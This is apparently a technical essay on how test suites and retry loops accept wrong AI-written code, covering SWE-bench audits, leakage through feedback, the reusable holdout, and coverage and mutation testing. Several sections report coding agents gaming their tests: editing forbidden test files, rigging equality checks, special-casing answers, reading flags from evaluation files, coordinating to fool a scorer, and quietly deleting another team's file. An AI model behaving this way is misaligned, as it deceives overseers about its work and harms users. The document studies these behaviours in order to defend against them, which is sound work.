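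The students overfitted too, and the repair tools did no worse than they did. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. The programs are only 13 to 24 lines long and the tools are old, but the students' results suggest that anyone who works towards a fixed set of tests can overfit.

### Passing patches on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for coding agents in 2024 and 2025, uses 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the project, including those the developers added with their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after 93 professional developers screened the original set for OpenAI. The published results studied here include at most one passing patch per agent and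 task, so they show how often wrong patches pass even when agents don't retry against the benchmark's tests.

Some of the wrong patches pass because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix, and leaves out the project's other tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents from around the end of 2024. On average, 7.8% of the patches broke something that the developers already had a test for. A team can catch these failures by running all its tests.

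Other errors come from the code around the tests, as they did with GenProg. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark's program for reading test logs misread test names, for instance when a log entry ran over two lines. This caused errors in the records for 54% of the Verified tasks. Correcting the program showed that 79 patches that had counted as passes were wrong.

Gao describes a more recent fault similar to the PHP one. In four attempts at one Django issue, an agent's edit broke code that the test runner needs at startup, so the runner crashed before reaching the requested tests. Three of the attempts ended with the issue unresolved. In the fourth, an agent using Devstral, a small open-weight model, reported the issue as fixed. A retry loop that accepts any run without reported failures, instead of requiring explicit passes, would have made the same mistake.

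The largest gap is in which inputs the tests cover. UTBoost uses GPT-4o to write additional tests and runs them on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. When the patch and the fix behaved differently, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. They found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests, and on those tasks 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. In one task, a function that fits a curve to x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch passed by removing the missing values from each list separately. But if only x had a missing value, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

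*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, searched much harder. It had GPT-5 write tests for each issue, loosen any that depended on details of the developers' fix, and add tests for relevant lines that no test had yet executed. The model then wrote deliberately wrong but plausible patches, and whenever one still passed, it wrote a new test to catch it.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed other cases.

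These scores allow a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. If the new tests are right, the leading agent's patches were wrong on 37.8% of all tasks. The original tests had accepted wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks, which is about 44% of the agent's wrong patches. For the next four agents, the false acceptance rate is between 35% and 40%. At a rate of 44%, a loop with three attempts at a task the agent cannot solve would accept a wrong patch 82% of the time.

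That average covers tasks with very different rates. On 249 of the 500, the new tests rejected nothing. But experienced developers wrote the tests for these respected projects, so a team that lets an AI retry against an ordinary test suite has little reason to expect a much lower rate unless it has measured one.

The tests for harder tasks are no better. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark in four programming languages, the same method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The fixed tests in programming contests also accept wrong solutions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, exposed such solutions by training a model to search for inputs on which two solutions disagree.

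### Unclear tasks and tests that are too strict

These audits use the developers' fix as their reference, but a patch can behave differently from that fix without being wrong. In one Django task from *SWE-ABS*, the issue asked for a change in how Django gives a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches passed the original test but failed when the password was a number, because they did not convert it to text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the receiving function accepts only text. One could object that the issue asked for the code to be restructured, not for it to handle numeric passwords.

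Wang and colleagues show how much the estimated share of wrong patches can depend on such judgements. They used a language model to write tests that would pass on either the agent's patch or the developers' fix and fail on the other. The tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not settle the other 51. On this evidence, about 8% of passing patches would be wrong if all 51 were acceptable, and about 28% if none were. Their own estimate, which also draws on the full test suites, is 11%.

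Strengthened tests can also reject correct fixes. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 of their new test suites and found 53 that required some peculiarity of the developers' fix. They corrected these by hand before reporting the 19.8%. With all rejections on those 53 tasks excluded, the share is still 15.2%.

SWE-bench Verified's tests also make the opposite error of rejecting working solutions. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’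 by broken tests* (2026), the tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required particular function names that the task never mentioned, and the tests for 18.8% checked unrelated features.

This is consistent with the other audits, because OpenAI looked at tasks that models failed, where overly strict tests show up, while the others looked at patches that passed, which can reveal only lenient ones. A single test can have both faults, for example if it requires a particular function name but tries only one input. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the tests are too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change, not as a general standard for solving the issue. This can also explain the leniency, since a developer who knows how the fix works has little reason to test for mistakes that the fix does not contain.

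Epoch AI, a research organisation, once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. The estimate did not measure how many wrong patches pass the tests for valid tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination probably makes the tests look better than they are. A model that has memorized the developers' fix will tend to submit a correct patch, which lowers the share of passing patches that are wrong. That share could be higher on new code, where there is no fix to memorize.

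Qi and colleagues acknowledge that correctness can be hard to judge in general, but report that the right behaviour was clear for every bug they examined, so ambiguity cannot explain the results for GenProg.

### What maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch even if it works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by asking project maintainers, who decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, to merge into the code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions.

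Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model. Maintainers do not always agree with past decisions, so METR mixed in human patches of known quality and adjusted the results for how often the maintainers rejected those.

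Maintainers may refuse to merge code that works. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* lists poor code quality among the reasons for rejection, along with breaking other code and failing to fix the issue. Maintainers will have to work with clumsy code for years, so for them, it is a false acceptance when a test suite passes it.

METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. A retry loop would give them that chance, but only for problems its check covers, so an agent whose only feedback is tests would not learn that its code is hard to read.

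### Security

Security is one of the requirements ordinary tests are least likely to cover, because it must hold for every input an attacker might send, and tests check only a few chosen inputs.

Qi and colleagues found patches that passed the tests but opened security holes. libtiff had a check against integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The check was faulty and sometimes rejected legitimate files. One test included such a file, but none included a file that the check should reject, so the repair tools removed the check. That reopened an old vulnerability through which a remote attacker could run code. In fbc, a compiler, the tools also removed an overcautious check that prevented a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

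Agents built on language models sometimes make the same kind of edit. In SymPy, a mathematics library, a check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. Wang and colleagues examined a patch by the agent CodeStory that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The tests passed, but with evaluation off, SymPy would then accept the imaginary coordinates the check was meant to stop. This is a nuisance in a geometry function, but the same edit to a check on who may read a file would create a security hole.

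Independent retries do not filter out faults that the tests miss, because for a given task, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong does not depend on the retry limit. Suppose a function must take a file's name and return that file from a public folder, and the tests request one file that exists and one that doesn't. A candidate that handles both requests correctly but also lets visitors read files outside the folder will pass.

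Adding an attack to the tests helps, but a different wrong fix may still pass, as happened when GenProg found 13 new wrong patches. For example, a name that begins with "../" refers to the folder above, so a new test could request "../passwords.txt" and require a refusal. If the test fails, an agent might change the code to delete every "../" from the name before looking up the file. The test would then pass because the public folder contains no passwords.txt. An attacker could still send "....//passwords.txt", which becomes "../passwords.txt" after the deletion.

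## When the generator learns what the check looks for

The agent in the last example saw a failing test for "../passwords.txt" and changed the code just enough to pass it. Retries like this are adaptive because each attempt uses information from earlier rejections. The formulas for independent retries assume that the solve rate (p) and the false acceptance rate (f) are the same on every attempt, but feedback can change both.

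If the generator cannot solve a task and f stays at 5%, a loop with four attempts accepts a wrong output 18.5% of the time. If feedback doubles f after each rejection, from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%, that rate rises to 59%. A team that measured f only on first attempts would find 5% in both cases. The bound of N × e on rare, harmful outputs also fails, because e may be far higher on the fourth attempt than on the first.

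### What failure messages give away

Suppose a check runs five hidden tests on the median function and reports the first one that fails. The message might say that the function should return 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A generator that cannot compute medians can add a line that returns 2.5 for that list. Each rejection reveals one more expected output, so by the sixth attempt at the latest, the generator can pass with a program that contains only a table of five answers and is wrong for almost every other list. With T tests, T + 1 attempts are always enough.

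Shorter messages also leak information. Suppose a function must answer yes or no for ten known inputs, and the check reports only how many answers were right. If the generator changes one answer at a time, the score shows whether each change helped, so the generator needs at most 11 attempts to pass. If the check reports only pass or fail, the generator may have to try all 1,024 combinations.

### The reusable holdout

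Statisticians met this problem in data analysis. An analyst fits a model to one part of the data and estimates its accuracy on another part, the holdout set. The estimate is sound if the analyst uses the holdout set once, but analysts often look at the result, adjust the model and test it on the same holdout set again.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who used the same holdout set to choose variables and to test the final model. The data had 10,000 variables and random labels, so no model could do better than chance on new data. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training set and the holdout set, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on the same holdout set. The analyst had used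 the holdout set only to confirm variables one at a time, but this still made it useless for judging the final model.

The paper also gives a general bound on the damage. Suppose a procedure fails with probability at most β on data it has not seen before. If someone chooses the procedure after receiving k bits of information about the data, there are at most 2^k possible messages, and so at most 2^k procedures they could choose. The probability of failure is therefore at most 2^k × β.

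The same reasoning applies to hidden tests. A candidate that is wrong for half of all inputs passes 20 randomly drawn tests with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. After the generator receives 10 bits of feedback, the upper bound on the chance of passing such a candidate rises to about one in a thousand. After 20 bits, the bound guarantees nothing, and three characters of ordinary text take up 24 bits. This is the worst case, and most messages help a generator much less, but a team cannot rely on the one-in-a-million figure once its loop returns error text.

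Feedback that says only pass or fail does far less damage if the loop stops at the first pass. Every attempt in such a loop follows only rejections, so the candidates are no better suited to these particular tests than a list written in advance. The probability that a wrong candidate passes within N attempts is therefore at most N × β, or about one in 100,000 for ten attempts against the 20 tests. This bound assumes that nobody has used the tests before. If a team reuses them across many tasks or sessions, the mix of passes and failures starts to carry information about the tests.

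Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a holdout set safely. The analyst queries the holdout set only through their algorithm, Thresholdout. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the holdout data, the algorithm only confirms the match. If the results differ, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of mismatches grows no faster than the square of that size. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in the simulation, but the settings used there were looser than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover that result.

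*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter design that answers only yes or no. A scientist explores one set of data, then uses the protected set to confirm hypotheses before publishing them. A coding loop could do the same by giving the agent full error messages for one set of tests and only a pass or fail result for another. Each time a candidate passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the hidden tests lose some of their value, so the team should set a limit on these failures and write new hidden tests when it is reached.

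### Four levels of access

What f measures depends on how much of the check the generator can reach.

If the generator learns only whether each candidate passed, f mostly depends on the gaps in the tests and the mistakes the generator tends to make, because the generator learns little from a rejection except that the candidate failed. A rate measured on independent attempts is then a reasonable guide, but it can be too low because a generator that would otherwise have repeated a rejected mistake may make a different one that passes.

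If the loop also returns error text, f can rise with each message, so a single value of f can't describe the check. A team needs to measure either f for each attempt or the per-task risk of the whole loop, using exactly the messages the loop will return in practice.

A generator that can read the tests' source code has every expected output from the start, so the table of answers can pass on the first attempt. Adding more visible tests only makes the table longer. In this case, f largely measures how often the generator writes code for the tests instead of the task. How often it does so depends on its training and instructions as well as on the tests.

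If the generator can change the tests or the program that grades them, any candidate can pass, so even excellent tests put no limit on f. GenProg did this by accident when it edited the PHP interpreter that ran its own test script. Restoring the original test files before the final run undoes the most direct kind of tampering. That may not be enough, because the candidate's code usually runs in the same process as the tests and can interfere with them.

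### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents exploit their tests. It uses tasks from existing benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. The instructions tell agents to stop and explain if they find a flawed test. In one task, a function counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have equally many even and odd digits. For one input the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent can pass any of these tasks only by violating the specification, so p is zero and the share of tasks passed equals the average per-task risk.

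The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each in two versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so a program can pass both only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the developers' original fix or an empty patch could pass. Agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests.

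GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were much lower on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Many agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that defeated the tests without changing them. In a Django task whose tests required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any string. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different answer on the second call. An agent with read-only access to the tests can still use either trick.

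Zhong and colleagues compared three of the levels of access described above. When agents could not see the tests, they passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary ones. Making the tests read-only restored performance on ordinary tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing. Agents could still write special cases or rig comparisons.

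The prompt also mattered. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict prompt that told the agent to stop if a test was flawed, and not to fit its code to that test, reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks the strict prompt had less effect, with a rate of 54% compared with 66% under a looser prompt. Letting agents stop and request human help worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A retry loop removes this option if it treats "this task is faulty" as an ordinary failure and prompts the agent again.

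Contradictory tests are an artificial extreme, but tests that reject correct work are common. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implies that at least 16% of its tasks had them. An agent that learns from an error message which function name such a test requires has not cheated, but the danger is that the same feedback also rewards cheating.

### Cheating by current agents

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025, and cheating rates vary widely among current models. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. As of early December 2026, the tracker covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat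 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

Faisal describes scenarios set in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. One agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have accepted the result.

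These rates count cheating in all runs, not passes among wrong candidates, so they are not false acceptance rates. They also come from scenarios built to reveal cheating. Still, they show that the choice of model can change the risk by a factor of almost 80 with the same checks. Even the lowest rate could matter in a long loop. If each of 100 attempts at an unsolvable task had a 0.8% chance of producing a cheat that passes, the loop would accept a cheat 55% of the time.

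Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which success means finding a secret string, or "flag". With the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but did so honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Models found published solutions online or read the flag from the evaluation's files. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information it was not meant to have. The flag in these cases is correct, so a check that compares it with the right answer will accept it, but the pass does not show that the model can do the task.

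In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system.

Agents can also direct their effort at the grader. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In a post of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats. The investigation covers one unusual incident and does not estimate how common such behavior is. It shows that agents can share what they learn about a check, so a retry loop is adaptive if the attempts can communicate, even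 when each one starts with an empty memory.

Published rates of cheating are more likely to be too low than too high. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search agents' records for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. Zhong and colleagues could measure how often monitors miss cheating, because every pass on their tasks was a cheat. Two Claude models used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent gave a deprecated database setting priority over its replacement, contrary to the task, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

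### When accepted outputs become training data

So far the generator has used feedback only within a run. If developers train the generator on outputs that passed, or reward it for passing, it carries what it learns about the check into every later run.

Training a model on the outputs a check accepts can raise the check's false acceptance rate. On the task with a 30% solve rate and a 5% false acceptance rate, 10.4% of accepted outputs are wrong. In a simplified case where developers train the model until it reproduces the mix of accepted outputs exactly, it would solve the task 89.6% of the time, and the other 10.4% of its outputs would be wrong but pass the check. The solve rate would triple, but the false acceptance rate would rise from 5% to 100%, because the model would no longer make any of the errors the check can catch. The accepted error share would still be 10.4%, and removing the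 check would not change it.

Tasks the model cannot solve have a worse effect, because every output the check accepts on them is wrong. If many of these errors exploit the same weakness in the check, training teaches the model a way to exploit it that it can use on other tasks. Real training is noisier than this, and developers try to filter out cheating, but they can remove only the cheating they detect.

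In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that models learn to favour the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework for how traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, training on many different checks may not prevent the problem, because a general habit of working out what the grader rewards would succeed against all of them.

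Learning to cheat may affect more than test results. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

A model trained on checks similar to a team's own has already learned something about what passes, so its attempts can be adapted to the team's checks even when the retry loop returns no feedback.

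### Whether feedback is worth the risk

Developers return error messages to help the generator find correct answers. If feedback raises the solve rate enough, the answers an adaptive loop accepts could include a smaller share of errors than those an independent loop accepts, even with a higher f.

The ratio of wrong to correct outputs among those accepted is ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t), so a higher solve rate p can offset a higher false-pass rate f. Suppose feedback raises p from 30% to 50% and every correct candidate passes. The odds that a candidate is wrong fall from 7:3 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3. If f starts at 5%, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong therefore falls as long as f stays below 11.7%. On a task the generator cannot solve, nothing offsets the rise in f. With ten attempts, a rise from 5% to 11.7% would increase the chance of accepting a wrong output from 40% to 71%.

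In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. If one task in ten has contradictory tests and every pass on the other tasks is correct, the loop accepts 74.7 correct outputs per 100 tasks instead of 72, and 3.8 wrong ones instead of 3.3. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 4.4% to 4.8%. The extra submissions are still worthwhile if a wrong output does less than 5.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

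That comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the agents also got more attempts, and independent retries would have raised both rates too. Most of the cheating also occurred when agents had only one submission. They could read the tests and run code, so they could adapt before submitting anything.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) isolated the effect of feedback on the solve rate. They used Lean, where a pass means the model has proved the stated theorem, so accepted errors could not distort the results. In one group of runs, they gave the model earlier failed proofs and their error messages. In the other, the model started afresh on each attempt. On 11 problems with up to 64 attempts, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 44.5% of runs with feedback and 62.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance with so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B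 succeeded in 24.5% of runs with feedback and 75.3% without, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The failed proofs seem to have done the harm. In a larger experiment with four attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover copied its own failed proof in 60.8% of attempts when the prompt included it, and Qwen did so in 16.6%. Qwen solved 18 of 167 problems when the prompt included its failed proof, 40 when error messages were added, and 45 when the prompt contained only an instruction to produce a correct proof. Feedback also took far more computing, because each prompt in the 64-attempt runs included thousands of words of history.

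These results weaken the assumption that feedback always raises the solve rate, but they don't show whether it helps coding agents. Both models are small, and Li and Li ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off. An error message from a large program may also reveal a fact that fresh attempts never would, such as which version of a library is installed.

A decisive experiment would keep the generator, the tasks and the computing budget fixed and vary only what a rejection returns: nothing, a score, or the full error text. A held-out check that never influences the retries would judge the accepted outputs. Some tasks would be ones the generator cannot solve, and the researchers would report p and f for each attempt. *ImpossibleBench* measured cheating but did not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. Li and Li did separate them, but used a check that leaves almost no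 room for cheating.

Even a good result from such an experiment could go out of date if the generator kept learning. In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study a player who tries out a strategy against an opponent that adapts, then decides whether to rely on it in the next game. If the decision to stop testing depends only on results that the opponent also sees, the opponent can behave predictably until testing ends and then change. They prove that no such rule can be reliable against every such opponent and still approve strategies that work. A tester can overcome this by keeping part of the stopping rule random and secret, but the number of trials then grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated chance of a wrong decision. The tester needs that many trials even if the opponent never adapts, unless the tester can rule out adaptation in advance,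 in which case the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For a tolerance of 1%, 1/ε is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. A model that its developers keep training on accepted outputs may be an opponent of this kind, but a model with fixed weights and no memory between runs is not.

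## Test coverage and mutation testing as measures of a check

Before letting an AI retry against a test suite, a team would like to know how many wrong programs the suite will accept. Since the 1970s, software engineers have asked a similar question about human-written programs, which is when a suite has tested them enough. A rule for deciding this is called an adequacy criterion, and the best-known criteria are coverage and the mutation score.

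### What would make a suite adequate

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that tests can show a program to be free of errors if the criterion for choosing the tests is both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if the program passes either all or none of the test sets that satisfy it. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of those test sets reveals it. A single test set is then enough, because a program that passes one would pass them all, and a program with an error would fail at least one.

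The median function that fails on lists of even length shows that a criterion can have one property without the other. The criterion "test only lists of odd length" is reliable, because the function passes every such test set, but it is not valid, because no such set reveals the error. The criterion "test any two lists" is valid, because some pairs include an even-length list, but it is not reliable, because other pairs miss the error.

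A tester who doesn't yet know what the error is cannot tell which criteria have these properties. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reports that researchers soon found that no computable criterion guarantees both, and turned to practical approximations. Engineers use these approximations either as a stopping rule, such as "test until every statement has run", or as a measurement from 0 to 100%. The survey adds that it remained unclear exactly how any such criterion relates to the correctness of software that passes the tests.

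### Types of coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute at least once. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) shows that tests can execute every statement and still miss a simple error. Its example divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 executes the division, but it would give the same result if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and".

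Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires tests to make every decision in the program come out both true and false. A decision can combine several conditions, and stricter criteria apply to each one. For example, a file server might have to refuse any name that contains ".." or begins with "/". The table shows the smallest sets of tests that satisfy each of four criteria for this decision.

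| Criterion | What the tests must do | Names tested | Wrong rule that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch (decision) coverage | Make the whole decision true once and false once | `../a`, `a` | Refuse only names containing ".." |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true once and false once | `../a`, `/a` | Refuse every name |
| Condition/decision coverage | Meet both requirements above | `/../a`, `a` | Refuse only names that meet both conditions |
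| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | `../a`, `/a`, `a` | None of these three |

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, but 2^n to try every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software in which two decisions had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that the tutorial explains, specifies statement coverage for software at levels A to C, decision coverage at levels A and B, and MC/DC only at level A, the strictest.

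All these criteria measure only the code that exists, so they cannot reveal missing code. If a candidate omits the rule about "/", its decision has only one condition, and the names `../a` and `a` give it full MC/DC. In a retry loop, each candidate has its own coverage figure, which can be higher just because the candidate contains less code. For example, a program containing only a table of the five expected answers has 100% coverage.

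Aviation practice reduces this danger by having engineers write tests from the requirements first, then measure coverage to find code those tests never reached. Such code means either a test is missing or the program does something nobody asked for. Coverage can serve the same purpose for AI-written code. An unexecuted block in an accepted candidate is worth inspecting, even if high coverage elsewhere proves little.

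### Full coverage without a single rejection

A test can execute code without checking what it does. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of 100 or more:

```
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

A test that calls this function with 50 and 150 and ignores the results gives full statement and branch coverage, but it would accept a version that doubles every price. It passes any wrong candidate that runs without crashing, so its false acceptance rate is close to 100%.

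Coverage also doesn't distinguish better test suites from worse ones when nearly all of them score well. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan et al., 2026), ten model configurations wrote tests for 100 Python classes with four different prompts. Among suites that ran, coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of model and prompt. Mutation scores varied more, from 90.2% to 96.2% across the models. Human-written suites scored 88.3%, but on a different subset of the classes, so this does not show that the models write better tests.

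Researchers call code "pseudo-tested" if a test suite executes it but every test would still pass if the code were removed. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, found a similar weakness in the checks on a deployed AI agent that builds interactive programs. A check for blank screens flagged none of 90 builds that people had labelled blank. The system also recorded a pass whenever it skipped a check, and across four sets of runs it skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. Recorded passes can therefore mean that the checks found no problems, that they cannot detect problems, or that they never ran.

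### Mutation testing, step by step

Introducing faults into code directly shows whether its tests detect them. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, prefers to call this a "falsification test" and considers it especially important when one agent writes both the code and its tests.

Mutation testing starts with a program that passes its test suite. A tool applies mutation operators, which are rules for small changes such as replacing a comparison, altering a constant or deleting a statement. Each mutant is a copy of the program with one such change. The tool then runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

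Suppose the shop's test suite checks that an order of 50 costs 50 and an order of 150 costs 135. The table shows what eight mutants return for those orders and for two others.

| Change | 50 | 150 | 100 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct program) | 50 | 135 | 90 | 99 |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 50 | 135 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 becomes 101 | 50 | 135 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 becomes 99 | 50 | 135 | 90 | 89.1 |
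| `>=` becomes `<` | 45 | 150 | 100 | 89.1 |
| `>=` becomes `==` | 50 | 150 | 90 | 99 |
| Condition always true | 45 | 135 | 90 | 89.1 |
| Condition always false | 50 | 150 | 100 | 99 |
| `*` becomes `/` | 50 | 166.7 | 111.1 | 99 |

The tests at 50 and 150 kill five of the eight mutants, for a mutation score of 62.5%. The change from `>=` to `>` survives because it affects only an order of exactly 100. A test at 100 kills that mutant and the one that raises the threshold to 101, so the score rises to 87.5%. A test at 99 kills the last mutant. Coverage was already 100% before these two tests were added, so it could not have shown that they were missing.

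Zhu and colleagues point out that statement coverage is a special case of the mutation score. If a mutation operator replaces a statement with one that aborts the program, any test that executes the statement kills the mutant.

### The two assumptions

There are far too many possible wrong programs to try them all, so mutation testing tries only those that differ from the original by one small change. Its inventors gave two reasons for choosing these.

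One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write programs that are nearly right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, state formally that either the program is correct or some program close to it is. Under this assumption, if the program passes every test and each close program that behaves differently fails at least one, those alternatives are ruled out and the program must be correct.

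The other is the coupling effect. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors in many cases also uncover much more complex ones. If so, a tester can use the simplest changes and ignore combinations of them. This saves much work, because a program with 1,000 single-change mutants has about 500,000 pairs of changes.

Zhu and colleagues call both assumptions very strong and not self-evident. They cite experiments in which tests that killed single-change mutants were also very successful at killing mutants with two changes, but say the connection to complex faults remained unclear. Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for simple programs that are tables matching conditions to actions, provided each rule leads to a different set of actions. Without that restriction, the coupling effect can fail. In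 their counterexample, eight test inputs kill every mutant of a program with four conditions but cannot distinguish that program from another that handles a ninth input differently.

#### Is model-written code nearly right?

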